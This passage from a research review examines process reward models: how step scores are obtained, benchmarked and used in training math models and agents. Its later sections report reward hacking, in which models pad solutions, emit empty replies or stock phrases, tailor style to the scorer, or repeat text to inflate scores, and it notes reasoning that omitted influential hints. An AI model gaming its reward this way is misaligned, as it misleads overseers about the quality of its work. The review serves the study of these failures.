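is high for solutions with right answers and low for the rest. The constant β sets the scale, and was 0.05 in the experiments. The score for a step is the same expression, added up over the tokens of that step only:

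r_t = β Σ log [πθ(y_i | x, y_<i) / π_ref(y_i | x, y_<i)]

If the trained copy gives a step 7.4 times the probability that the reference copy does, the logarithm of the ratio is 2 and the step scores 0.1. If the two probabilities are swapped, the step scores −0.1.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these scores, q_t, satisfies

q_t = β log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

where E is an average over the ways the reference copy might continue from step t. The result lies between the average and the maximum of r(y) over those continuations, much as if it were a compromise between a soft and a hard label.

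However, r(y) is the model's own score for a solution, and that score may be wrong. The equation holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the scores for whole solutions, but not that either is accurate.

The method also gives the model little help finding a mistake. Training depends only on a solution's total score, so two steps that score 0.5 each count the same as two that score 0.9 and 0.1. The model can learn which steps matter only by comparing many solutions.

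### Judges that write before they score

A general-purpose language model can judge steps without special training. It reads the problem and the numbered steps, writes out its checks, and marks which steps are wrong. Developers train generative PRMs to do this. ThinkPRM, from *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), writes a chain of thought about the solution before scoring the steps. *GenPRM* (2025) adds code, so such a judge could check the line 16/64 = 2/6 by dividing out each side and finding that the results differ.

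*ScalePRM* (2025) describes two formats, one with only a verdict for each step and one with a written reason before each verdict. Zheng and colleagues explain in their survey that software can turn a verdict into a number by comparing the probabilities the judge assigns to "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Longer checks can improve the scores, but they take more computation each time the judge runs.

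Even when a judge writes out its reasons, whether it measures validity depends on how its developers trained it. According to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, the developers of ThinkPRM and GenPRM trained them on critiques by larger reasoning models, after filtering the critiques with human step labels or Monte Carlo estimates. *StepWiser* (2025) trains its judge on step labels based on final answers. If a mistaken step is labeled correct because the completer later repaired the mistake, training rewards the judge for calling that step correct too.

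### Testing whether a scorer finds the first mistake

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether scorers can find mistakes. It has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade school to Olympiad level. For each solution, the scorer must identify the first step that contains an error or report that there is none. To get a prediction from PRM scores, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 give the third step as the prediction. If the first error was in the second step, the scorer gets no partial credit.

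People with doctoral-level mathematical training marked as errors any wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing justifications that affected whether the solution was valid. The researchers dropped a solution if three out of five annotators couldn't agree on it. This removed about 30% of solutions, so the test leaves out many of the most debatable cases.

The final score, F1, combines the accuracy a on flawed solutions with the accuracy b on sound ones:

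F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A scorer that approves everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 is 0. Researchers usually multiply F1 by 100.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* compared many scorers on this test in September 2026.

| Scorer | Where its step judgments come from | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo labels | 28.9 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | Human labels | 56.5 |
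| ThinkPRM, 14 billion weights | Human labels and a larger model's critiques | 59.1 |
| GenPRM, 32 billion weights | Monte Carlo labels and a larger model's critiques | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | Prompting only | 79.4 |
| o1-mini | Prompting only | 87.9 |

The scorers also differ in their base models and training data, so the table doesn't show that prompting is better than human labels. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with no training as a judge, scores 63.8 and beats the PRM trained on human labels, which uses an older but larger model with 7 billion weights. A better base model can evidently make up for a lack of step labels.

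The first two PRMs in the table share a base model, but their training solutions differ. Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by labelling the same 860,000 solutions in two ways. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 40.1, and the one trained on a language model's judgments scored 46.5. A PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5 with less than a third as many solutions, but those solutions were different from the 860,000.

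The detailed results fit the two kinds of labelling error. On one set of Olympiad-level problems, the PRM trained on the new Monte Carlo labels accepted only 41% of the sound solutions, compared with 97% for the PRM trained on a model's judgments, as would be expected if Monte Carlo labels often mark valid steps as wrong on hard problems. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd had the opposite fault. On the hardest set, Omni-MATH, it accepted 95% of the sound solutions but located only 4% of the errors, for an F1 of 7.7.

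Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and the language model agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, but a PRM trained on it did about as well as one trained on all of the language model's judgments.

A ProcessBench score also depends on what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a proof into the formal language Lean and labels it by whether the proof checker accepts it. These labels count the first unjustified step as an error, even if the step is true, whereas ProcessBench ignores a missing justification that doesn't affect the solution's validity. The researchers suspect that this difference explains most of the points their verifier loses on ProcessBench, but they haven't tested this directly.

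A proof checker can also reject correct mathematics because of a poor translation. In one *LeanPRM* example, a step correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. It got a bad label because the translation referred to the relevant theorem in a form that Lean's library didn't accept.

### Blaming the weakest step

TIPS gets step labels without paying for them by training a judge to predict final answers. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) offer another way, based on the idea that reasoning is only as strong as its weakest step.

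An implicit PRM adds up its step scores, so when an answer is wrong, training pushes down equally on every step's score. Jia and colleagues instead train a model to estimate, at each step, the probability p_t that the solution contains an error by that point. A solution is wrong if any step contains an error, which suggests using the highest p_t as the score for the whole solution.

When they tried this, the model made meaningful predictions only at the last step, where it could see the whole solution. They therefore replaced the maximum with a weighted average:

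P = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = exp(p_t / α) / Σ exp(p_j / α)

The constant α controls how strongly the average favors high values. A very small α makes the average almost equal to the maximum, and a very large α gives every step equal weight. Training moves P towards 1 if the final answer is wrong and towards 0 if it is right.

A four-step solution with a wrong answer might have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. With α = 0.2, the weights are about 1%, 1%, 49% and 49%, whereas equal credit would give each step 25%. P is 0.88, and training raises it almost entirely by raising the last two values. If the answer had been right, those two values would have been false alarms, and training would mainly have lowered them.

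The model can learn where errors are because sound beginnings also occur in solutions that end correctly, and training on those solutions lowers the error probabilities it assigns to such beginnings. Jia and colleagues prove that, if α is small enough, a model that minimizes the training loss labels every point correctly. The proof assumes that sound beginnings are not vastly more common in failed solutions than in successful ones, and that solutions labelled as correct contain no errors.

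If the labels come from final answers, the second assumption fails for flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, so training lowers the error probability that the model assigns to that step. The model can learn that the step is invalid only by generalizing from fractions like 25/75, where crossing out the 5s gives a wrong answer. Flawed positives are more common on harder problems. Among ProcessBench solutions with the right answer, annotators found errors in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH.

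With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the base model, the weakest-link method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.5 for an implicit PRM and 27.8 for a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, using the same base model, scored much higher, at 56.5.

In another experiment, Jia and colleagues used PRM800K's step labels to decide whether each whole solution was sound, which removed the flawed positives. They trained the weakest-link method on only these whole-solution labels, and with the best α it came close to a PRM trained on every step label. This suggests that mistakes in solutions with right answers cause much of the gap with human labels, although the experiment used a different base model and different solutions.

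### What counts as a step

All of these methods require solutions to be divided into steps, except the implicit PRM, which can score single tokens. *ProcessBench* used a language model to divide its solutions again into complete steps, because some were broken into fragments and others combined several arguments in one paragraph. *StepWiser* also splits reasoning into coherent chunks, and the survey by Zheng and colleagues describes a method that sets step boundaries based on the model's confidence.

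How a solution is divided into steps can change whether a PRM flags it. If a PRM wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 10% of sound ten-step solutions. If the same solutions are divided into 100 steps and the error rate per step stays at 1%, that figure rises to about 63%. Longer steps reduce this problem, but then a bad score may apply to a paragraph with five claims and not show which one is wrong.

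The idea of a first error also works best for solutions that never revise earlier steps, because a strict grader will fail a step even if the model later corrects the mistake.

### Why an agent's actions are harder to score

A reader can check a line of algebra using only what is on the page, but judging an agent's action may require facts that its written record leaves out. For example, deleting a file can be harmless or disastrous depending on whether there is a backup, which the record may not show.

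Zhang shows that such a record may not even reveal whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent edits a settings file in half of its tasks, leaves it alone in the other half, and always succeeds. The agent may be deciding when to edit based on something the record leaves out. If so, two opposite cases would produce the same record. In the first, the edit was essential whenever the agent made it and would have been harmless in the other tasks, so on average it raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. In the second, the edit was unnecessary whenever the agent made it and would have ruined the other tasks, so on average it lowers the chance by 50 points.

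Running the task again from the same point would settle the question, but agents are hard to restart halfway through a task. They also take very different kinds of actions, such as searching, saving notes and sending messages, so a score that suits one kind may not suit another.

Judges also have trouble. *PRO-Step* (2026) trained a PRM for an agent that answers questions by searching, using labels from QwQ-32B. The researchers measured how well these labels agreed with a stronger model's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added "new useful information". Reasoning steps made up just 10% of the sample, so the last figure is less certain.

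The TIPS judge that scored 85.2 on ProcessBench found the first bad action in only 49.1% of agent records, though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual result. That gives agents' step scores the same weakness as Monte Carlo labels in math. Instead, the paper has a program check each operation against a contract based on the types of data it accepts and returns. If an operation should return a date, the program can reliably catch it returning a name, but it can't tell from the type alone whether a date is the right one.

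## Do models trained on steps do better than models trained on answers?

Models trained on step scores usually solve a few more math problems than models trained only on final answers, and agents trained on step scores sometimes complete many more tasks. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and some of the gains might shrink if developers gave answer-only training more attempts per problem. Few studies have checked whether step scores also make the reasoning sounder.

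### The first comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Some versions started by imitating the human-written solutions that come with the problems, which is a form of step-level supervision because the model learns to copy every line. Other versions started from a prompt with five worked examples.

Each version then went through repeated rounds in which the model wrote solutions, the software selected some, and the model trained on those. With final-answer reward, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem and the software selected from those with the right answer. With an outcome reward model (ORM), the software took the highest-scoring solution. With a process reward model (PRM), the software built each solution one step at a time, taking the best of 96 candidates for each step. The PRM had learned from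 human labels on 1,560 solutions.

In testing, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a reward model helped choose one. Annotators then looked for mistakes in 200 solutions per model that had reached the right answer. The last column of the table shows how often the answer was wrong when the model wrote only one solution, which separates the effect of training from that of selection.

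| Starting point | Reward in training | Trace error | Wrong answers, choosing from 96 | Wrong answers, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answer | 12.4% | 16.6% | 36.4% |
| Five examples | ORM | 5.5% | 13.8% | 31.5% |
| Human solutions | Final answer | 3.7% | 14.2% | 35.0% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 3.4% | 12.7% | 31.2% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 3.8% | 12.9% | 34.4% |

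The paper's best-known result is a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, but this doesn't measure the benefit of rewarding steps. The 14.0% comes from PaLM-540B, an earlier and larger model that was prompted but not trained on these problems. The 3.4% comes from a model trained against an ORM, whose labels were based on final answers.

Uesato and colleagues make a fairer comparison, with trace error of 12.4% for final-answer reward, 5.5% for an ORM and 3.8% for a PRM. But the model with the 3.8% error had also started by imitating human solutions. The three models that started this way had almost the same trace error whatever their reward, and a difference of 0.4 percentage points is less than one solution in a sample of 200. For a model trained only by imitation, using an ORM to choose among its solutions also cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%.

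Although the ORM learned from final answers, its judgments matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the finding may not hold outside math, where bad steps are more likely to lead to results that score well.

Rewarding steps made little difference to the number of right answers. With one attempt, the model trained against the PRM did only slightly better than the one trained on final answers, and the model trained against the ORM beat both. Without a reward model, training on human solutions led to 22.3% wrong answers and final-answer reward led to 23.5%, even though final-answer reward required only the final number for each problem, not a full solution.

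Sound steps did help the system avoid wrong answers by declining questions. When it declined the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident, the share of wrong answers fell about fivefold for models that had imitated human solutions, but only threefold for the model trained on final answers from five examples.

Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels in 2023, on competition problems. When a PRM chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, its choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an ORM. This best-of-N test shows that step labels made the reward model better at picking correct solutions, but it didn't measure whether they would make a model better at producing them.

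The two reward models were also trained on different data. The ORM had about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while most of the PRM's solutions had wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison that used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained every new reward model on the same solutions. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from the large PRM than from an answer key, which counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

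The PRM also did better than the ORM on 234 questions from science and math exams released after the base model's training data was collected. Choosing among 100 solutions to each question, the PRM got 72.9% right and the ORM got 63.8%. Taking the most common answer gave 61.3%.

OpenAI said that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. Its experiment supports this for choosing among solutions, but training is a harder test because the model can learn to hack the reward. In *VeriGate*, training a model directly against combined process reward model (PRM) scores raised those scores, while the share of answers that passed the verifier stayed flat.

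### Why DeepSeek-R1 trained on answers

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions from DeepSeek's report, lists the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also wrote that using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that having to retrain the PRM complicates the whole process.

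DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version, using GRPO with simple rules that checked the answer and the format. For R1, it added several stages, including an initial round of training on prepared examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reward hacking in another part of the project, where a learned reward model scored how helpful responses were. The reward hacking could make the model worse at complex reasoning.

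Training R1-Zero took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, or roughly 100,000 GPU-hours. At that scale, a PRM would have had to score a huge number of steps, and the model would have had many chances to exploit errors in the PRM's scoring.

R1's success showed that answer-only reward can make a large, well-pretrained model very accurate. It doesn't show that step scores would have made R1 worse, because R1's developers abandoned an early attempt at step scoring without a full-scale comparison. R1's correct answers are also weak evidence that its reasoning was sound. In Anthropic's experiments, R1's written reasoning often left out planted hints that had influenced its answers.

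DeepSeek's reasons also apply to some tasks more than others. An agent's actions already come as separate steps, and a proof checker can verify each line of a formal proof. DeepSeek later used a learned verifier to train DeepSeekMath-V2, its proof-writing model.

### Comparisons on math problems

The most direct recent comparison is Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with only half a billion weights, on GSM8K with GRPO. The reward was

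R = λ · R_process + (1 − λ) · R_outcome

where R_outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and R_process is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution. A penalty discouraged solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The table shows accuracy on all 1,319 test problems, and the share of solutions with valid reasoning in a sample of 45 problems.

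| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 56% |
| Answer only | 53.75% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30% | – |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40% | – |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% |

The model rewarded only for steps scored 10 points higher than the model rewarded only for answers. Every version had the same number of attempts and training rounds, so extra sampling doesn't explain the gain. However, the step reward used a worked solution, while the answer reward used only a number. Also, with five attempts per problem, many groups of attempts would have had identical scores under the answer-only reward, so the model would have learned nothing from them.

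According to the paper's abstract, step rewards produce more valid reasoning, but the model trained on steps alone did worse in the paper's own results. Only 10 of its 45 solutions were valid, compared with 18 for answer-only training and 27 for the mixture with 90% of the weight on steps. The difference from answer-only training could be due to chance, but the difference from the mixture probably isn't. The model trained only on steps also wrote the longest solutions, which sometimes repeated steps or contradicted themselves. In the mixture, the small reward for the answer may have kept the steps relevant to the question.

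The mixture with 10% of the weight on steps did worse than using no step reward. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the step and answer rewards conflicted. GRPO's scaling may be part of the reason. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only in their step scores, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight of 0.1, so the step scores count in full. The dip may also come from an unlucky run, since the results table gives one figure per mixture with no spread across repeated runs.

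Other methods combine the signals so that the final answer stays in charge. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, add a PRM's score to the usual advantage but treat right and wrong completions differently. A right completion gets its full PRM score as a bonus. A wrong one gets

S_i − mean(S over the wrong completions in the group)

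so the wrong completions' bonuses add up to zero.

In one example, a model must find the maximum of an expression with four variables. It sets all four equal and answers 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The working is tidy, and the PRM scores it 0.736. Wrong completions in the group average 0.643, so its bonus is only the difference, 0.093.

This subtraction improves the average update. An equal bonus for every wrong completion makes wrong answers more likely as a group, and the subtraction removes that effect. The paper describes the subtraction as a way to reduce noise and says, incorrectly, that it leaves the average update unchanged.

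The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest problems in a competition math dataset. On the MATH-500 test, their method got 74.9% right, compared with 69.7% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO that they ran with answer-only reward. On problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, their method scored 59.0% and DAPO scored 52.0%. Their method used 8 attempts per problem to DAPO's 16, but it also ran a PRM with 7 billion weights on every attempt, so it may not have used less compute overall.

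*From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids a PRM by giving intermediate results their own answer keys. Another language model breaks a reference solution into a series of subproblems that ends with the original problem. The model being trained solves the whole series in one completion, and the software compares its answer to each part with the answers to the same part in other attempts. If the model gets parts 1, 2 and 4 right but part 3 wrong, only the first two earn credit, which discourages guessing the later parts. In half the attempts, the model sees only the original problem and is rewarded only for its final answer, because users will ask the problem without the subproblems.

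On seven math tests, this method beat GRPO by an average of 4.1 points for a model with 4 billion weights and 1.9 points for one with 14 billion. On the three hardest tests, the smaller model also gained 4.6 points when it had 64 attempts at each problem, so the method did more than make its usual answers more reliable. Unlike GRPO, the method requires extra work to prepare the smaller problems. Its rewards still depend on answers, so a model could get every part right through invalid steps, although those steps would have to lead to the right answer several times in a row.

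### Long tasks for agents

When an agent takes dozens of actions before its result is checked, rewarding only the final answer makes it harder to tell which actions helped. *FALCA* (2026) trained agents to find information through many rounds of searching. About 66% of GRPO's groups of attempts had identical rewards. Adding rewards for individual turns and longer segments raised the average score from 61.2 to 64.7. The trained agents also searched and wrote more, so some of the improvement came with more computation per run.

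Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, got step scores from a decision model, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. They gave it the record of an attempt and asked whether each action made progress towards completing the task. They didn't train it or give it any labelled examples. The credit for an action is

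c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

where p is the decision model's probability, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all the actions in the group of attempts. The software multiplies c by a weight and adds it to GRPO's advantage. If the average score is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.2, an action that scores 0.7 gets a credit of +2, even if every attempt in the group failed.

In the first round, all eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and in 14 of 16 groups on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one failed ALFWorld attempt, the decision model gave high scores to opening the fridge and taking the potato, and near-zero scores to actions that did nothing.

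After 150 rounds, Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 90.0% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 66.3% for GRPO alone. In rooms it had never seen, the figures were 92.9% and 63.7%. On WebShop they were 72.2% and 59.1%. Both methods had the same number of attempts. Scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20 per run, and the ALFWorld runs finished sooner than GRPO's because successful attempts are shorter. (This leaves out whatever it cost to develop the decision model.)

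The gains were smaller when Fan and colleagues started from GraphGPO, which already gives actions separate credit and compares attempts that pass through the same situation. Adding the decision model's scores still raised its results from 88.6% to 94.0% on ALFWorld and from 73.8% to 75.9% on WebShop. Much of the improvement over GRPO therefore came from having some form of step credit.

The first method of computing credit failed on WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying scored below average and searching scored above it, and the agent learned to browse more and buy less. The researchers fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another. They could detect the problem from the first round's scores, before any training.

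In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) use a model to find an important action but not to score it. Their method, ProVer, gives a language model a successful attempt at a task and the failed ones, and has it identify the short segment that made the difference. The software then restores the situation before that segment and runs the agent eight times from there, and does the same for the situation after it. If the agent succeeds in 2 of 8 runs from before the segment and 6 of 8 from after, the segment gets extra credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the difference is zero or negative, it gets no extra credit.

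The table gives the average success rate on ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task called SearchQA, for two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model.

| Training method | 2 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.07% | 60.12% |
| GRPO with extra attempts | 53.60% | 59.79% |
| GRPO plus a language model's direct scores for actions | 54.26% | 62.28% |
| ProVer | 59.43% | 64.40% |

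The method in the second row gets as many extra attempts as ProVer, so ProVer's gains of 5.4 and 4.3 points came from how it used those attempts. For the larger model, ProVer generated 2% to 17% more text than GRPO, depending on the task. A training round took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on SearchQA. The choice of segment also mattered. On SearchQA, segments chosen by a language model raised the chance of success 58.5% to 72.4% of the time, compared with 19.5% for random segments. A small model was good enough to choose segments, and GPT-5.4 did no better than the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini.

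Eight runs from each side of a segment is a small sample. If the agent's true chance of success is 25% both before and after the segment, the second set of runs will still have more successes about 39% of the time, so some useless segments get credit. ProVer also needs at least one successful attempt, so unlike the decision model's scores, it can't help when a whole group fails, which is when answer-only reward is least useful.

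### More attempts instead of step scores

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that answer-only reward looks weak on long tasks because developers sample too few attempts. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email and payments. If the agent completes a task 5% of the time, a group of 8 attempts has a 34% chance of containing both successes and failures, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance.

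An agent trained with groups of 32 and no step scores completed 86.9% of the standard test tasks and topped the public leaderboard in February 2026. With the same limits on turns and text, the model averaged 32.4% over four attempts before training and 83.2% after. Similar training raised the score of a model with 9 billion weights from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

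Pu and colleagues then changed one setting at a time. Reducing the group size from 32 attempts to 8 lowered performance by 16.4 points. Splitting each batch of attempts between two updates, so that the second update used attempts from a slightly outdated model, lowered it by 17.4 points. These effects are as large as most of the gains other researchers report for step scores, so a poorly tuned GRPO baseline could make step scores look better than they are. However, each result comes from a single run, and the run with smaller groups also used a quarter as many attempts in total.

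They also tried giving partial credit for the share of final checks that an attempt passed, which lowered the score by 1.8 points. Every action in an attempt still got the same credit, so this didn't test step-level supervision. *ProCredit* (2026) tested the distinction directly on tasks where software could check an agent's progress along the way. Crediting progress at the turn where it happened helped, but adding the final amount of progress to an attempt's score or spreading it over all the tokens didn't help at any model size.

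Extra attempts did nothing for GRPO in the ProVer comparison, but that result is compatible with the case for more attempts because the control added only as many as ProVer used, far short of the fourfold increase that Pu and colleagues tested. Their AppWorld run used about 259,000 attempts, while each decision-model run used 19,200. The tasks and models differ, so these figures don't show which approach needs less compute, but they suggest that good step scores can replace some of the sampling that answer-only reward needs.

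### Where step scores make the most difference

The clearest evidence that training on steps does better comes from long tasks. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gave models n separate number puzzles to solve in one attempt. With one reward for solving all of them, the signal-to-noise ratio of each update shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2), where p is the chance of solving one puzzle. The number of attempts needed for an equally reliable update therefore grows as 1/pⁿ. If p is 0.8, going from 5 puzzles to 20 requires about 28 times as many attempts. Crediting progress at each turn avoided this growth, and its advantage widened as the researchers added puzzles. Separate puzzles are an easy case for crediting steps, because each has its own answer to check. On more realistic tasks, *AttnSR* (2026), which uses the model's own attention to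 decide which earlier steps deserve credit, also reported results consistent with larger gains on long, complex tasks than on short ones.

Even on long tasks, training on steps doesn't help if the step scores are bad. As a control, Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a simple rule that rewarded any valid, non-repeated action that had an effect. After 60 rounds, the agent completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model. It had learned to look around and check what it was carrying, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) found that even a capable decision model's scores depend on how the question is worded and what information the model is given. The scores were most useful when the model was also shown what happened after the action.

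Step scores are much more reliable for formal proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* used the proof checker to score each tactic (a single command in a proof), which worked better than rewarding only complete proofs in most settings. A complete formal proof is already sound, so step scores here help the model find more proofs rather than make the accepted ones more valid.

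Stronger models may gain less from training on steps. The advantage of solving smaller problems first was 4.1 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger one, and ProVer's advantage fell from 5.4 to 4.3. A stronger model fails less often, so answer-only reward already gives it more to learn from. But two pairs of models can't establish a trend, and a developer can always choose harder tasks, on which a stronger model would fail more often. None of these 2026 comparisons used a model with more than 14 billion weights, so they are a weak guide to training the largest models.

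Almost all the gains are measured in right answers or completed tasks, which doesn't show whether the model's steps were sound. In the two studies here that checked the reasoning, reading a few hundred solutions or fewer per model, the training signal alone didn't determine how sound it was. Uesato and colleagues got a low trace error with every reward once the model had imitated human solutions and a reward model chose among its answers. Palandye and colleagues found that a single reward, based only on steps, produced both the most right answers and the fewest valid solutions. FAPO, which lowers the reward for right answers reached through flawed reasoning, raised accuracy and showed some signs of sounder reasoning, but it judged the steps only after checking that the final answer was right.

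## What faults can rewarding steps teach?

A model can earn higher step scores without reasoning better. How it can do this depends on how the training software combines the scores and on what the scorer misses.

### Padding and the weakest step

Suppose a process reward model (PRM) scores each step between 0 and 1, and the software adds up the scores. A solution with three good steps at 1.0 each gets 3. A solution with ten trivial steps, such as restatements of the question, gets 9 if each step scores 0.9, so training favors the padding. If the software uses the lowest step score instead, the good solution gets 1.0 and the padded one gets 0.9, so training favors the good solution.

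Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame most PRM reward hacking on this kind of addition. Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often judge each one by its weakest step. Standard reinforcement learning instead credits a step with the sum of all the rewards from that step onwards. Their method, PURE, gives step t the credit

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

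where r_t is the score of step t, n is the number of steps and w is the weakest step. Steps after the weakest one get no credit.

In one example, a model takes three steps to plan a solution and six to carry it out, with several mistakes. Adding up the scores gives the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every solving step a negative credit. The model can therefore increase its reward by planning without solving anything. Under PURE, all nine steps get negative credit, and the first wrong step's credit is the most negative.

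Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems, using a PRM trained on human labels. The table shows average scores over five math tests.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% |
| Final answers only | 48.3% |
| PRM, summed scores | about 30% |
| PRM, weakest step | 49.3% |
| PRM, weakest step, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

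Training collapsed at round 25 when the step scores were summed. With the weakest-step rule, the model matched the accuracy of answer-only reward on one test in about 30% as many rounds. The 53.3% result is less impressive than it looks, because most of its gain over answer-only reward comes from a single test with 40 problems. The same mixture beat answer-only reward by 2.7 and 3.8 points on two other base models.

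The weakest-step rule delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At round 270, the model trained only on the PRM's scores began giving empty replies or phrases like "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday". The PRM scores each step based only on the text up to that point, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this in Cheng and colleagues' main runs.

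In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse when they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on AIME problems, again using the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 rounds, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The weakest-step rule scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so an extra step can lower the score but never raise it. A single safe sentence that scores 1.0 therefore ranks above a real solution whose hardest step scores 0.8. A reward for the final answer gives the model a reason to go on and solve the problem.

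### Writing for the scorer

Tiwari and colleagues also trained the model against a PRM that estimates the chance of success, using its score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. To find out what the PRM was rewarding, they had another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average PRM score |
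|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, since nearly all the model's answers to the training problems were still wrong. The model was too weak for these problems from the start, so it had few sound solutions to learn from. A stronger model might do better with the same PRM.

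A test on ordinary solutions could easily have missed this weakness. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded existing solutions, the scores from a larger PRM in the same family changed by only 0.02 on average. They recommend training a model against a PRM as a stress test before relying on the PRM.

Repetition can also earn high rewards. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang and colleagues describe a model that had to add up the first nine terms of a sequence. It correctly worked out that the middle term was 9, which makes the sum 81, but wrote "9 · 99". It then wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms" over and over, until the text broke down into fragments like "Let9". With two kinds of PRM, rewards rose quickly as responses became longer and more repetitive, while accuracy fell.

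One remedy is to score each step as log(1 − h), where h is the chance of going wrong at that step. A step that can't go wrong scores log 1 = 0, so repeating it earns nothing. Ten steps with h = 0.1 total about −1.05, which is worse than the total of 0 for three steps with h = 0. This is a form of potential-based shaping in which the potential is the logarithm of the estimated chance of success.

A model trained with this method, without any answer checks, scored 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary PRM and 76.2% for answer-only reward. Taking the logarithm of the scores can't fully explain the gain, because when Zhang and colleagues did this with an ordinary PRM, the model's responses became very short and it scored only 71.4%. They attribute the difference to how their method's scores combine into an estimate of whether the whole solution is right.

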